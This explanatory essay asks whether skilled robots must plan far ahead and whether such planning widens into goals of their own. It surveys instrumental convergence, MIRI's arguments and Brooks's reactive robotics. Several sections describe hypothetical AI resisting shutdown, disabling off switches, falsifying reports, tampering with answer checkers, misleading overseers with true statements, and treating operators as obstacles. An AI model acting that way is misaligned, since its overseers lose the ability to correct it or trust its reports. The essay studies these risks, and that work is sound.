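# Physical Competence, Long-Term Planning and Wider Goals in AI Agents

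## What the question is

Researchers and companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act in the physical world, such as arms that pack boxes, cars that drive themselves and humanoid robots that load dishwashers. One argument about dangerous AI is that a machine that is good at hard physical tasks must plan over the whole length of those tasks, and that such planning tends to grow into pursuit of outcomes beyond the task as the machine becomes more capable. If this argument is sound, progress in robotics is also progress towards agents with aims of their own; if not, a machine might lay bricks for years without developing any wider goals.

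The argument combines two claims. The planning claim is that doing physical tasks well requires consequentialist planning over the length of the task. The widening claim is that such planning tends to extend beyond the task as the system becomes more capable. A *physical task* is one whose goal is a state of the material world, such as a cleared table or a finished bridge. *Consequentialist planning* means choosing actions because a model of the world predicts that they will lead to a desired outcome. The term does not imply a moral theory.

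Either claim could be true without the other. Chess programs search many moves ahead and do nothing beyond the board, so planning far ahead is not always dangerous. Someone might also accept that powerful planners are dangerous but doubt that a robot needs to be one to be good with its hands.

### Task length and planning horizon

Catching a ball takes a few seconds, tidying a kitchen takes about an hour, and building a bridge takes years. These are *task lengths*, the time from the start of a task to its completion. An agent's *planning horizon* is how far ahead it predicts when choosing its next action. The horizon need not be as long as the task, but some of the planning claim's appeal comes from assuming that it must be.

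An agent can complete a long task without planning far ahead. Suppose a robot tidies a kitchen using a simple *policy* (a rule, written or learned, that maps what an agent observes to what it does). It goes to the nearest thing that is out of place, puts it where it belongs, and repeats this until nothing is out of place. The job takes an hour, but the robot never looks more than about ten seconds ahead. A second robot empties the dishwasher first because it predicts that the dirty plates will need the space. Its planning horizon is perhaps half an hour. Both leave the kitchen tidy, and an owner who came home afterwards could not tell which robot had done the work.

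An agent can catch a ball by predicting where the ball will land and running there, or by continually correcting its own movement based on where the ball appears now. The second method is *reactive control*, which means choosing actions from present or very recent observations without predicting later consequences.

A machine may be able to help build a bridge without planning far ahead, even though bridges look like the hard case for anyone who doubts the planning claim. Somebody has to look ahead, because builders must order steel months before they need it and concrete has to cure before it can bear a load. But the engineers who drew up the design and the schedule may have done that planning, so that on a project lasting years, the machine on site plans only minutes ahead, for the next pour. People who make the planning claim usually have in mind a different sort of machine, one that could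 run the whole project alone, discover that the ground was softer than the survey had indicated, and redesign the foundations.

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, uses the term "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems that behave in some ways as if they chose actions for their results, but use no explicit model and make no explicit forecasts. A program that has learned the video game Pong may repeat the moves that won last time. A rat runs through a maze by repeating turns that led to food before. A spider's web catches prey because natural selection, which has no model of anything, favored spiders whose webs did so.

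All of these depend on the surroundings staying much as they were. If the walls of the maze move, the old series of turns no longer reaches the food, but a rat with a *world model*, an internal representation that lets it predict the effects of its actions, might work out a new route. Much of the dispute over the planning claim is therefore about how much kitchens and building sites vary, and how much of that variation a learned policy can handle without looking far ahead.

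An agent's persistence can also be described without referring to its internal workings. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses *wanting in the behaviourist sense* to mean that a system reliably brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. A robot could want a tidy kitchen in this sense and still plan only ten seconds ahead.

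### Wider means and wider ends

If a machine does plan over the full hour, or the full span of years, the widening claim covers two different things it might do. Both depend on the *task scope*, the outcomes and means authorised by whoever set the task. *Wider means* are steps outside the task scope that an agent takes to complete the task. *Wider ends* are outcomes beyond the task that the agent pursues for their own sake.

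A kitchen robot uses wider means if it forces a locked cupboard to put a pan away, or bars the door to keep people out until the worktops are clean. Once the kitchen is tidy, it has no more reason to do either. A robot whose goal had become tidiness anywhere would have wider ends. It might finish the kitchen and start on the neighbours', or hide the food so that nobody could cook again. Similarly, a machine working on a bridge project would be using wider means if it falsified a soil report to keep to the schedule. It would have wider ends if it had come to pursue construction for its own sake and went on buying land and steel after the bridge had opened.

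The scope of a task is often unclear. A kitchen robot may plainly move the chairs to sweep under them without being told it can, but few owners would say it may move the neighbour's car to get the rubbish out.

The arguments for wider means and for wider ends are separate, though readers often take the first as support for the second. The argument for wider means is about usefulness. A machine with exactly the goal its owner gave it can still have a reason to disable an alarm that is in its way. An argument for wider ends needs an explanation of where an extra goal would come from, and the usual explanation is training. Soares, for instance, separately claims that a system trained towards some target need not end up wanting that target in particular, and says he offers even less argument for this than for the link between long tasks and wanting. Money would help with almost any goal, but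 that is no evidence that a machine will come to value money for itself. A long record of robots stealing parts to finish their jobs would not be evidence of that either.

Behaviour offers a rough way to tell wider means from wider goals. Strong chess programs protect their pawns, which can look like a drive to do so, but Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* points out that a strong program will give up a pawn as soon as that offers the best chance of checkmate. An agent that does something only because it helps should stop when it no longer helps. If a robot keeps hoarding parts after the bridge is finished and there is nothing left to do with them, wider means are a poor explanation.

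The distinction also matters when choosing a remedy. An owner can remove some of a machine's reason for using wider means by making the authorised route easier or the unauthorised one less worthwhile. A machine with wider ends would still have its other goal after these changes.

### Instrumental convergence

The best-known argument that an agent's goals will widen is about instrumental goals. A *final goal* is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because that helps it reach something else. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Arbital gives the example of aeroplane passengers, nearly all of whom have bought tickets because they needed them to travel, rather than because they especially like buying tickets.

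Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, posted *The Basic AI Drives* on his website in 2007 and published it in a conference volume early the next year (Omohundro 2008). The paper opens with a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He summarized the core of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if the robot's goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means it can't play, then it should try to stay on. By the same reasoning, it should try to acquire resources, because computation and physical action both use matter, energy, space and time.

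In a talk on the paper (transcript posted as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He also assumed that it can model the future effects of its actions, at least to some degree. He therefore assumed from the start that the robot does consequentialist planning.

He then argued that such systems would become more consistent over time. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards. Rivals can exploit inconsistent preferences, so competition removes some of them, and a system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove the rest. A fully consistent system would behave like the rational agent of economics, weighing each outcome by its value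 and its probability. So the robot of the opening page is a planner that can also inspect and improve itself, which few chess programs can do.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches, so it makes no sense to expect the program to look for ways of winning outside that space. This seems right about ordinary chess software, which can look twenty moves ahead without representing the plug that powers its computer. The argument is less reassuring about robots, because a kitchen robot works in the same physical world as its off switch and the people who might press it. But the robot's world model may cover plates, cupboards and the positions of its own arms and still omit the switch. The range of things a machine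 can make predictions about is what matters, and being in the physical world does not determine that range.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea in general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some things, he argued, would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed five. Imagine an agent whose final goal is a finished bridge some years from now:

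- Self-preservation: it can do more for the bridge if it is still running.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning that its final goal stays as it is: if someone changes the goal to a car park, the bridge may never go up.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning makes for better decisions about the bridge.
- Technological perfection: better methods build more with less material and energy.
- Resource acquisition: steel, money and computing power all help.

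Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", and he is mainly concerned with a hypothetical agent that is far better at these than any human. His argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent has a goal extending some way into the future, so an agent building a bridge has much more reason to preserve itself than one catching a ball. He also accepts that an agent may not find extra resources worth the effort if they are hard to get.

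One of his footnotes shows that an agent can pursue a small goal by very wide means. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips makes them, then uses spare resources to check the count and the specification, then checks again. Each check adds less than the one before. But if the agent loses nothing by gathering and using resources, and no other action has a higher expected value for it, it never has a reason to stop checking or to stop gathering resources for more checks, even though its goal is still just 32 paperclips.

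David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that certain things would help an agent reach its goal, and that agents will probably pursue them. A third arm would help a kitchen robot, but that is no evidence that the robot will try to get one. Bostrom connects the two claims by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it, which again presupposes an agent that chooses by working out what helps. Critics also dispute particular instrumental goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

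Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the version that most people remember, which is that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he wrote that a robot whose sole directive was to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. It would not need a fear of death or a programmed survival instinct. This example is the closest of the well-known illustrations to ordinary physical work, but the argument depends very little on the coffee. Russell's robot has one fixed purpose, can foresee that someone might switch it off, and chooses whatever makes success most likely. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, adds that the traditional agent also takes its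 objective for granted, and that a robot unsure of what its owner wants can have reason to leave the switch alone.

The arguments of Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell all start with a planner and work out what it would do. The planning claim must instead infer a planner from skill at a task, and none of the three arguments supports that inference. A robot that brought coffee by following a learned policy, without predicting anything about its off switch, would not have a planner's reason to interfere with that switch.

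A machine without foresight may still be unsafe. In one scenario from Arbital's entry on convergence, programmers give a system more computing power, the system does better, and training reinforces whatever behaviour led to the extra power. The system could then develop a habit of gathering resources without ever predicting their use. The entry treats convergence as a default with exceptions, such as an agent whose task is bounded and whose goals include a penalty for large effects on the world.

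### Three positions

Soares and those who agree with him hold that hard, long tasks in an unpredictable world require a machine that plans and keeps working around obstacles, and that a sufficiently capable machine of this kind will treat its owners' attempts to stop it as another obstacle. Others reject the first claim for much of physical work. They hold that a robot can be dexterous and useful, even over a long job, while planning only a short way ahead. A third position accepts that some tasks need long-term planning but denies that this planning must widen in scope. On this view, a machine can plan years ahead to finish a bridge and still pursue only the outcomes, and use only the means, that its owner authorised.

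## The case that hard physical tasks require planning, and that planning widens

The fullest case for both claims comes from Soares, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and from people close to them. They wrote it in pieces over several years, and no single text contains every step. Applied to physical work, the pieces make this argument:

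1. People can describe a hard physical task only by its result, because nobody knows in advance which actions will produce it. *(Supports the planning claim.)*
2. The world is too large and too surprising for anyone to prepare a response to every obstacle beforehand. *(Planning claim.)*
3. A machine that succeeds anyway must work out responses as obstacles appear, and keep returning to the same target. *(Planning claim.)*
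4. The skills it needs for this are general, so a machine that can get round a collapsed trench can also get round obstacles of other kinds. *(Wider means.)*
5. Many good plans include steps that make later planning easier, such as gathering information, money or computing power. *(Wider means, and possibly wider ends.)*
6. People who try to stop or redirect the machine are among the obstacles. *(Wider means.)*
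7. Training does not fix a machine's target exactly, so the outcome it pursues is probably not quite the one its builders wanted. *(Wider ends.)*

### Planning across subjects

Unlike chess programs, which plan only about the board, people make plans that cross subjects. In Arbital's example, a player makes a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, uses the prize money to hire a car, and takes the car to a supermarket to get milk. Yudkowsky, who wrote the entry, calls this *cross-domain consequentialism* and counts it among the critical features of human intelligence. One way to do it is backward chaining, in which the planner starts from the milk, asks what would bring it about, asks the same about each answer, and stops at something they can do now.

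A machine running a bridge project alone would need to follow chains of effects. For example, soft ground means deeper piles, which need more steel and therefore a bigger loan, and the bigger loan means talking to the bank about the opening date. A machine that only lays the bricks doesn't need to reason this way. But a planner that can follow effects from the soil to the bank can probably also work out that being switched off would leave the bridge unfinished. Arbital traces strategies such as resisting shutdown and deceiving the programmers to some degree of consequentialism and some grasp of the relevant subjects, both of which a machine would need to run a large project alone.

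### The nanosystem

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about these claims in a long written conversation, with Soares as moderator. Ngo was the more hopeful of the two. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to report any one of his points as his main idea, because he argues about whatever the other person doubts.

His example of a hard task was to build self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules, release them into the open air, and have them melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He meant this to illustrate the rough size of the task, not as a proposal. He believes that someone will have to use AI for one very large act that stops everyone else from building a lethal system. Readers who doubt that premise can still use the example as a test case, because it is a physical task that nobody has ever done and it takes place in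 an open world full of complicated details.

Much physical skill comes from practice, but a machine can't practise tasks like building nanotechnology or burning all the GPUs. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky points out that a million failed training runs at the first would cost too much, and that people would notice a thousand failed attempts at the second. The machine therefore has to apply abilities it learned on cheaper problems to a task it has never practised.

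Yudkowsky doubts that an ability that carries over that broadly can be sharply limited. In the dialogue with Ngo, he compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Training on red cars produces the skill with blue cars whether or not anyone wants it. A designer might hope for a system that refuses to drive blue cars, but that system would still have the skill to drive them.

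Yudkowsky made the same point about chipping flint handaxes, one of the oldest physical skills. He wrote that there is by default a deep connection between chipping handaxes and taking over the world, if the learner picks up the skill in a very general way. Natural selection rewarded humans for chipping axes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains went on to build nuclear power stations, which selection had never rewarded. Beavers, by contrast, build dams with specialised abilities that don't extend to other tasks. Yudkowsky thought an AI could perhaps build nanosystems in that specialised way, but not by default, and he did not know how to make one that would. Iron claws would presumably help many animals, yet none has evolved to find ore and smelt it.

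Humans are the only example of the general kind of learner, but comparing them with other animals doesn't settle which tasks require generality. No animal plays chess, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, yet chess programs play it without being general. He also conceded that a shallow system with a vast memory for patterns might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach. If designing nanosystems turned out to be no different in kind from predicting how proteins fold, which AlphaFold 2 does without any wider abilities, he allowed that people might safely leave it to a successor of that program. In some of his scenarios, limited AI learns to drive cars well before any AI becomes dangerous.

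His version of the planning claim is therefore much narrower than the claim that physical work requires planning. A robot can fail to load a dishwasher a million times and do little harm beyond breaking some dishes, and in simulation it does almost none. Bridge building is an intermediate case, because nobody can build a million bad bridges to learn from, but engineers have built many good ones and written down how they did it.

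### The work and the engine

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where in a system to look for consequentialism. Yudkowsky advised looking at the outcome first. An *outcome pump*, an idea that grew out of a story he wrote about time travel, is a device that selects a future in which a chosen outcome happens and produces whatever action leads there. He asked people to picture an AI that maximises paperclips as a malfunctioning time machine, with no mind at all, whose outputs result in more paperclips. The time machine has no beliefs and imagines nothing, but if someone set it to produce a finished bridge, it would still produce a forged soil report if that led to the bridge.

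One reader of the transcript wanted to distinguish between outcome pumps, which are effective when seen from the outside, and consequentialists, which have a certain internal structure. Yudkowsky told the reader to forget about the internal structure for now: "Understand the work before understanding the engines." Elsewhere in the exchange, he compared his argument to thermodynamics, whose laws apply to every engine, even if its inventor points out that it looks different from the one in the textbook.

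Ngo asked about a poet who writes line by line, planning only a few words ahead, and ends up with a long, highly polished poem. A robot that tidies a whole kitchen while looking ten seconds ahead is similar. Yudkowsky replied that planning is one way to succeed at search, which means picking good actions from many possible ones, and that a strong enough search is dangerous however it happens. He thought that when a cat misses a mouse, small parts of its brain change and do slightly better next time. As far as he knew, the cat does not imagine futures across many subjects.

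On this view, the search behind a skilled movement may have already happened, during evolution or training. That makes the claim hard to refute, since every competent system has some history of selection behind it, but it also weakens the link to widening. If a robot's policy was trained in a million simulated kitchens, the enormous search that produced it ended with training. That search cannot extend to a situation the simulations left out, such as an owner walking across the room to pull the plug, whereas a planner can search for a response when the situation arises. Yudkowsky acknowledges the difference in one place, where he remarks that people search more explicitly than cats do and that this is part of why people have spaceships.

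Arbital looks at two proposals for getting the results without a planner. An oracle would only answer questions, but many of its proponents want to ask it for plans. An imitator would only copy a human, but humans plan, so an accurate copy must contain planning somewhere. Ngo suggested a system that writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that it might be somewhat less dangerous, but said anyone could turn it into the dangerous kind by giving it the actual situation as its hypothetical one.

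### A surprising world

Two years later, Soares restated the case with very little theory of search. Some people were asking when those who had predicted "agents" would change their minds, since language models did not seem to want much. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects or a book series with a lot of foreshadowing. He regarded the models' apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks as more or less the same fact.

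He starts from the premise that the world is large, an agent sees little of it, and things keep happening that no advance plan allowed for. Each time, the agent can give up, pursue something else, or find another way to its original goal. Only an agent that nearly always finds another way will finish a long task. Suppose that a project contains fifty setbacks and that failing to recover from any of them ends it. An agent that recovers from each one 95 per cent of the time will finish about 8 per cent of such projects, while one that recovers 99.5 per cent of the time will finish about 78 per cent.

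Soares illustrates wanting in the behaviourist sense with an image from Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might begin to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. His real example is humans, who have targets such as a good meal and find something else to eat when they have hunted one prey animal to extinction.

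The link between long tasks and wanting seems almost tautological to Soares, and in one respect it is, because he defines wanting so that any machine that reliably succeeds at a task full of obstacles wants the outcome. He also says that wanting is a matter of degree, so an AI can be partly goal-oriented. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays already acts as if it wanted checkmate. By this measure, a kitchen robot might partly want a tidy kitchen if it can work around scattered toys and spilt flour but not a power cut.

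The definition leaves open the hardest questions, which are whether real tasks contain obstacles too varied for a stock of learned responses to handle, and whether a machine that gets past some obstacles will get past others that its makers never thought of. It also does not establish that hard tasks require planning. Soares comes closest in saying that a system which skilfully makes long-term plans and sticks to them probably contains some fairly strong optimisation, but that remark assumes the planning.

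One reviewer of the 2023 post valued it for its point about incentives. Investors complain that AI cannot yet found and run a company by itself. The same failure to pursue long-term goals reassures people worried about AI, but engineers are working to change it. The reviewer still voted against including the post in a yearly selection, partly because Soares had not engaged with the known replies.

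Later statements are shorter and firmer. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat that Yudkowsky co-wrote, covers goal-oriented behaviour and wrong goals in separate parts. The version on MIRI's site describes problem-solving over a long time horizon as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". A longer extract, which a blogger reposted in *The problem with advanced AI* (2025), adds that being goal-oriented seems very close to necessary for superintelligence but is not enough, since the chess program Stockfish is goal-oriented and is not a superintelligence. A machine needs both the ability to strategise and adapt and the disposition to use that ability readily on a wide range of tasks. For example, a robot might be able to work out a way round a locked door but still stop and wait for its owner when it meets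 one. Soares's post had not separated the ability from the disposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to cause those AIs to want things. The claim appears in the online *Resources for Chapter 3* ("Learning to Want") of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They use "want" much as Soares did in his 2023 post, but unlike the near-tautology in that post, this claim describes a tendency, so researchers can look for exceptions.

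### Remembering responses and working them out

Why should a machine look ahead at all, if it could learn a very large stock of responses? Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, give the most direct answer. They call a task hard when it has four properties:

- Only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions succeed.
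- People can specify the task only by its outcome.
- It involves things that the AI did not learn in its initial training.
- It needs many different skills.

Telling someone to bake a cake and letting them work out how is more outcome-oriented than giving them exact instructions. Gillen and Barnett are interested in much larger examples, such as the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer.

They also define a consequentialist goal precisely. Write *A* for an agent's early actions, *S* for the later state of the world, and *G* for success at the goal. The goal is consequentialist if

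P(*G* | *S*, *A*) = P(*G* | *S*).

Once you know the outcome, knowing what the agent did tells you nothing more about whether it achieved a goal of this sort. Finishing a bridge is such a goal, but finishing it without lying to the inspector is not, because an identical bridge could be built with or without the lie. Gillen and Barnett call conditions on the agent's actions constraints, and they think a mixture of goals and constraints describes a powerful AI more accurately than goals alone.

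The argument for planning is that it takes less computation than preparing for every obstacle in advance. Someone or something has to work out how to overcome each obstacle, either during training or during the task. Doing it all in training means computing responses to countless obstacles that will never come up, whereas a machine that plans can wait, see what has gone wrong, and work out a response then. Such a machine has to store the outcome it is aiming for so that it can test whether a response is any good. A machine with only prepared responses also has no way to handle an entirely new class of obstacle.

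How much this proves depends on whether the obstacles interact. Suppose a project has twenty stages and one of ten things goes wrong at each. If the builder can handle each problem separately, two hundred prepared responses are enough, and a trained policy could easily hold them. If the right response depends on everything that has gone wrong so far, there are 10²⁰ possible histories by the final stage, too many to prepare a response for each. Most problems in a kitchen are separate. For example, a robot can pick up a dropped fork without considering what happened to the milk. On a building site, the right response to soft ground depends on whether the steel has arrived.

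Long projects also require learning. Scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, a way of doing complicated integrals numerically, because they needed them for the work. Gillen and Barnett argue that an AI doing such work would have to notice what it didn't know and learn it. A human who chose its lessons would need to understand the problem as well as the AI did, and would slow the project down badly. If they are right, the range of things a machine can predict can grow after it is deployed, and a world model that began with piles and cranes might come to include the people who can switch the machine off.

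The paper claims only that such an AI will be approximately consequentialist. A walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from a fall. The paper expresses fair confidence in most of its individual claims, but warns that a mistake somewhere could change its conclusions dramatically.

### Steps that make later steps easier

Daniel Kokotajlo and a co-author argue that a planner would pursue things besides its immediate task because most good plans include steps towards making better plans. They call this P2B, a deliberately recursive acronym for "plan to P2B better". For example, someone reading a phone while walking through a building glances up to see where the door is, so that a moment later they know where to reach for the handle. Similarly, an agent that cannot reach its goal in one obvious move can first put its future self in a better position to reach it. The instrumental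 goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed are all instances of this one strategy.

Kokotajlo and his co-author accept that they define planning so broadly that the thesis is nearly trivial. Their definition includes, for example, a set of habits that gives much the same results as calculation.

Most steps of this kind are also harmless. A machine unsure about the ground under a bridge would order more boreholes, and any owner would welcome them. P2B explains why a planner prepares, but it does not show that the preparations will exceed the task scope, and a planner that sees an obvious step straight to its goal should take that step instead. The value of preparation also depends on the length of the task. Spending a year gathering money and computing power would not help a machine clear a table by lunchtime, but it might be worthwhile for a ten-year construction project.

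The same account also explains how wider means could lead to wider ends. Calculating the consequences of everything is slow, so agents replace parts of the calculation with habits. An agent that has repeatedly found money useful may end up pursuing it without checking whether it still helps, as many people do. A robot would need many experiences in which gathering resources like money paid off to develop the same habit, and loading dishwashers doesn't provide them.

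### Overseers as obstacles

Soares argues in the 2023 post that to finish long tasks, a machine must be very good at noticing that something has upset its plans, understanding what it is, and removing it or finding another way to proceed. Its owners may eventually realise that it is pursuing something they neither trained it for nor asked for, and when they try to shut it down, they become another obstacle to its plans.

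Soares had worked out a version of this in his notes on the 2021 dialogue, where he compared a plan that works to a laser, with all its parts pointing the same way. To hit a small and distant target, the laser must be able to refocus in fog and correct for stray mirrors. Shutting the machine down is like scattering the beam, and giving it a new aim is like holding up a mirror. A safe plan would have to correct for fog and mirrors in general but not for the ones that operators put there, and Soares thought this a very unnatural thing to ask for.

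Researchers at MIRI tried to design such an agent, but Yudkowsky reports in *AGI Ruin* that they found no coherent formula for one that would accept shutdown without also trying to cause it. Some proposals aimed to make the agent indifferent to its shutdown button. A few of these turned out to describe an agent equivalent to one that was certain nobody would ever press the button, and that agent will tend to leave the button out of its next design as useless.

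Banning particular tricks may not help much either. Arbital describes a *nearest unblocked strategy* effect, in which an agent blocked from one route to an outcome often takes a very similar route that is still open. Gillen and Barnett give the example of a ban on false statements, which an agent can obey while misleading people with carefully chosen true ones. Similarly, a machine ordered never to falsify a soil report might commission ten surveys and file the most convenient one.

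Whether a machine treats people as one more obstacle depends on how it acquired its skill. A box and an owner can both block a robot's way through a door, but anybody who trains kitchen robots will train them from the start to push boxes aside and wait for people, so a robot's skill with boxes need not transfer to its owner. Soares's argument requires either that the skill be general enough to override that training or that the robot meet an intervention it does not recognise as one. Gillen and Barnett are more cautious. They see the danger in a machine ending up with the wrong goals or constraints, and do not think that a machine able to do hard tasks must pursue outcomes by any means necessary. Ngo, Paul Christiano, Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes have replied, in different ways, that a capable planner can stay within limits, whereas Rob Bensinger holds that most plans able to succeed at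 the hardest tasks are dangerous in themselves.

### Targets that nobody chose

Soares uses evolution to explain how training could produce wider ends. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on more of their genes, but those humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. In their surroundings, these things went together with passing on genes, so aliens watching early humans might have concluded that passing on genes was their goal. The difference became clear when humans invented contraception. Soares expects an AI to end up in the same way with a tangle of goals that were only correlated with its training target.

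In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that once a machine's abilities begin to carry over to new situations, they carry over further than good goals do. His reason is that false beliefs produce wrong predictions, so training corrects the beliefs, but a wrong goal may match the intended one on every training task. Training then has no mistakes to correct, however far the two goals diverge elsewhere.

Gillen and Barnett describe one way this might happen. Suppose an AI learns to solve puzzles, and its trainers give it a low reward whenever it tampers with the program that checks its answers. The trainers hope to instil something like a moral rule, but they may instead have instilled a false belief that tampering does not work. That belief leads to the same behaviour, but if the AI later discovers the truth, it may start to tamper. An AI that has to keep learning to finish its work is more likely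 to make such discoveries.

On Soares's account, the machine never had its owner's goal, and greater capability only gives it more opportunities to act on the difference, so its goal does not really widen. A robot that had learned to want bare worktops would behave perfectly in every kitchen where clearing the worktops was part of tidying up, but given more freedom, it might throw out the toaster. Long tasks have little to do with how such a goal arises, since training on ten-second tasks could produce the same error. A persistent machine would do more damage with it, however. The error could also make the goal narrower than the task, as with a robot that cares only about its own worktops and so would never start clearing the neighbours'.

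*The Problem* argues that most of the goals a superintelligent AI could have would be very bad for people, and that most of the states of the world it could try to produce are incompatible with human life. But a robot trained in kitchens does not get its goal at random from all the possible ones. How far training narrows the range of goals matters at least as much as how many bad goals the range contains.

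## The case that physical skill needs little planning

Gillen and Barnett's argument for planning is that no machine could store a response to every obstacle in advance. One reply, with a long history in robotics and the study of animals, is that a machine may not need to store much, because it can look at its surroundings to see what to do next. A kitchen robot, for example, can tell whether it has work left by checking the worktop for dirty plates. On this view, physical skill comes mostly from quick, well-tuned responses to whatever the senses pick up at each moment.

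### Brooks's layers

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built a mobile robot called Shakey in the late 1960s. It took camera images, used them to build a description of the room, searched for a series of actions that would reach its goal, and only then moved. It was slow, and its builders had to furnish its rooms with plain blocks that its vision program could recognise. If someone moved a block while Shakey was planning, the plan was out of date.

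Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed building robots in a different order. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), he divided the controller by what the robot could do, and listed eight levels of competence:

1. Avoid touching things.
2. Wander about without hitting anything.
3. Explore.
4. Build a map and plan routes with it.
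5. Notice changes in surroundings that normally stay the same.
6. Reason about the world and perform tasks.
7. Make plans for changing the world and carry them out.
8. Reason about how objects behave and adjust the plans accordingly.

The builder gets the lowest layer working on a real robot before adding the next. A new layer can read signals inside the layers below it and replace some of them with its own, but the lower layers keep running. Brooks called the design a *subsumption architecture*. If a higher layer fails, the robot loses the ability that layer added but can still avoid walls.

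His first robot of this kind, Allen, had the bottom three layers. The first treated each nearby object its sonar detected as a force pushing the robot away, and halted the robot if something was directly ahead. The second chose a random heading about every ten seconds. The third looked for a distant place and steered towards it, overriding the random headings. When a person stepped in front of Allen, the first layer moved it aside and the third then corrected its course. No layer planned a path between people, though someone watching Allen cross a crowded room might have thought it had planned one.

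The top two levels on the list make plans, so in 1986 Brooks still had a place for planning in a complete robot. He took a more radical position in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), arguing that explicit models of the world get in the way of simple intelligence. Jordanous (2020), in a retrospective also called *Intelligence without Representation*, writes that Brooks wanted to remove both explicit representations and specially prepared surroundings from his experiments. Brooks summed up the idea in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) by saying that "the world is its own best model". A robot that looks again whenever it needs to know something never has an outdated map. The paper's title alludes to how elephants manage well in the world without any skill at the games AI researchers were using to measure intelligence.

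Brooks also appealed to evolution, which took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects and far less to get from insects to humans. He inferred that moving and reacting are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can do both. But the time evolution took is a poor measure of difficulty. Reasoning may have appeared late because few animals had a use for it. The argument also gives little support to the hope that robots will do without planning, because if Brooks was right, planning would be easy to add to a robot that could already move and react well.

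### Herbert

Jonathan Connell, a student of Brooks, built the best-known test of how far this approach could go. His robot Herbert roamed the offices of MIT's AI laboratory, looked for drink cans, picked them up and carried them home. Connell's report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989), describes more than 40 independent behaviours running on 24 loosely connected processors. They fall roughly into these groups:

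| Stage | What the behaviours sense | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting about | Walls and objects nearby, through proximity sensors | Follow walls and turn away from obstacles |
| Finding a can | A can-like shape, through a laser rangefinder | Turn and drive until the arm is in front of the can |
| Reaching | The wheels have stopped turning | Extend the arm and search for the can with sensors on the hand |
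| Grasping | Something has broken a light beam between the fingers | Close the hand |
| Going home | The hand is holding something | Pull in the arm and travel home by compass and proximity sensors |

The groups did not send messages to one another. After the laser behaviours had lined the robot up with a can, the arm behaviours detected that the wheels had stopped and started to reach. The hand closed on anything that came between its fingers, whether or not the arm had been reaching for it. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks points out that a person could therefore hand Herbert a can. The robot would close its fingers, pull in its arm and set off home, although it had skipped most of the usual steps. A robot following a stored plan would have needed a special rule to handle this.

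Most of Herbert's behaviours kept no memory, and the rest kept it for only a few seconds. The errand took minutes and had several steps that had to happen in order, but the robot did not store that order anywhere. Instead, each action changed something that the next group of behaviours could sense. For example, sensing a can in its hand made Herbert head home, so it needed no plan telling it when to return.

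Herbert was also very unreliable. There is no record of it completing a whole can-collecting trip without a fault, and by 1998 no other robot built purely on subsumption had matched what it could do. The sensors and motors of the 1980s may have been part of the problem. But the design also made higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so a builder who changed a low-level behaviour, or even the vehicle, might have to redesign the whole controller. And a robot that forgets everything within seconds can keep searching the same empty office. Herbert is good evidence that a robot can carry out an errand of several steps without a plan, but not that it can do so dependably.

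### Running to where the ball will land

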